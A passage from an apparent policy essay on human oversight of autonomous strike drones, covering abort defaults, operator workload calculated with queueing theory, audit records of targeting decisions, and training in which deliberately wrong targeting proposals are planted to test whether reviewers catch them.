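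But the army can still carry out some of the 98 strikes later. If the target is a depot, the army can attack it again the next day, having lost a drone and some time. Aborting has worse consequences when the target is a launcher that may fire within minutes. A sensible default would be to abort, except against targets that are military by nature, that someone has recently confirmed and that have no civilians nearby. A warship at sea or a launcher in open country would usually qualify as an exception, but a depot at the edge of a town would not. The commander should have to choose any exception before launch, and the drone needs a safe place to come down if it aborts, since it will still be carrying explosives.

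### How many drones per operator?

A limit on the number of drones per operator should be based on how many decisions the operator must make at about the same time, not on how many drones are in the air.

Even an operator who could just keep up on average will fall behind when decisions come in bunches. If requests arrive at random and each review takes the same time, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

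wait = busy share × review time ÷ (2 × (1 − busy share)).

If each review takes 30 seconds and 60 requests arrive an hour, the operator is busy half the time and a request waits 15 seconds on average. At 108 requests an hour, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 135 seconds. A drone flying at 185 km/h would cover almost seven kilometres before anyone looked at its target. A limit close to the operator's theoretical maximum of 120 requests an hour would therefore offer little protection.

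Limiting how many drones each operator controls would require more operators or smaller attacks, which is a serious objection for Ukraine, where Russia hunts drone crews. The right number depends on the task, and the planned American demonstration with ten or more LUCAS drones under one operator would be a good opportunity to measure it. The testers could put civilian vehicles among the targets and count how many the operator fails to notice as the number of drones rises. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could then use the results to set a limit for all the services.

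### Records and planted errors

After a strike, investigators need to know what the people who approved it could see. A useful record would contain the images on the screen, the age of the database entry, any warnings, how long each person took, who approved the attack, and what the drone would do if it lost its link. The 2023 directive already requires that the relevant personnel be able to audit the technologies and data sources in weapon systems. A comparable rule for targeting software would let investigators tell whether an officer ignored a warning or never received it.

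The records would be easy to store. At 100 megabytes per target, records of all 13,000 targets in Iran would take up 1.3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Secrecy is a better objection to keeping them, because an enemy who captured the records would learn sources and methods. Officers may also become more cautious if they know that someone will examine their decisions, and they could miss some fleeting targets as a result. And records don't help the public if the government withholds them, as it has with the Minab report. But commanders could also use them during the war, for example to find a team that approves every proposal within 20 seconds.

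Training with deliberate machine errors tests whether such a team actually checks the machine's proposals. Instructors mix wrong proposals into an exercise, such as a water tanker labelled as a launcher, and tell the reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Airport security similarly inserts pictures of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In targeting, the planted errors must stay in a training system that can't send anything to a weapon.

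The West Point experiment gives some support for this, since the cadets had practised with feedback and seldom followed wrong advice. But it did not compare training with planted errors to ordinary training, so it can't show how much the errors add. The exercise also needs plenty of correct proposals, with feedback on those too, or it may teach officers to distrust the software even when it is right, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

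The main burden is staff time, because a fair test needs many errors. A reviewer who catches 18 out of 20 scores 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. Pooling results across a whole unit gives a better estimate. If the unit catches far fewer errors at 60 proposals an hour than at 20, its commander has evidence for slowing down.
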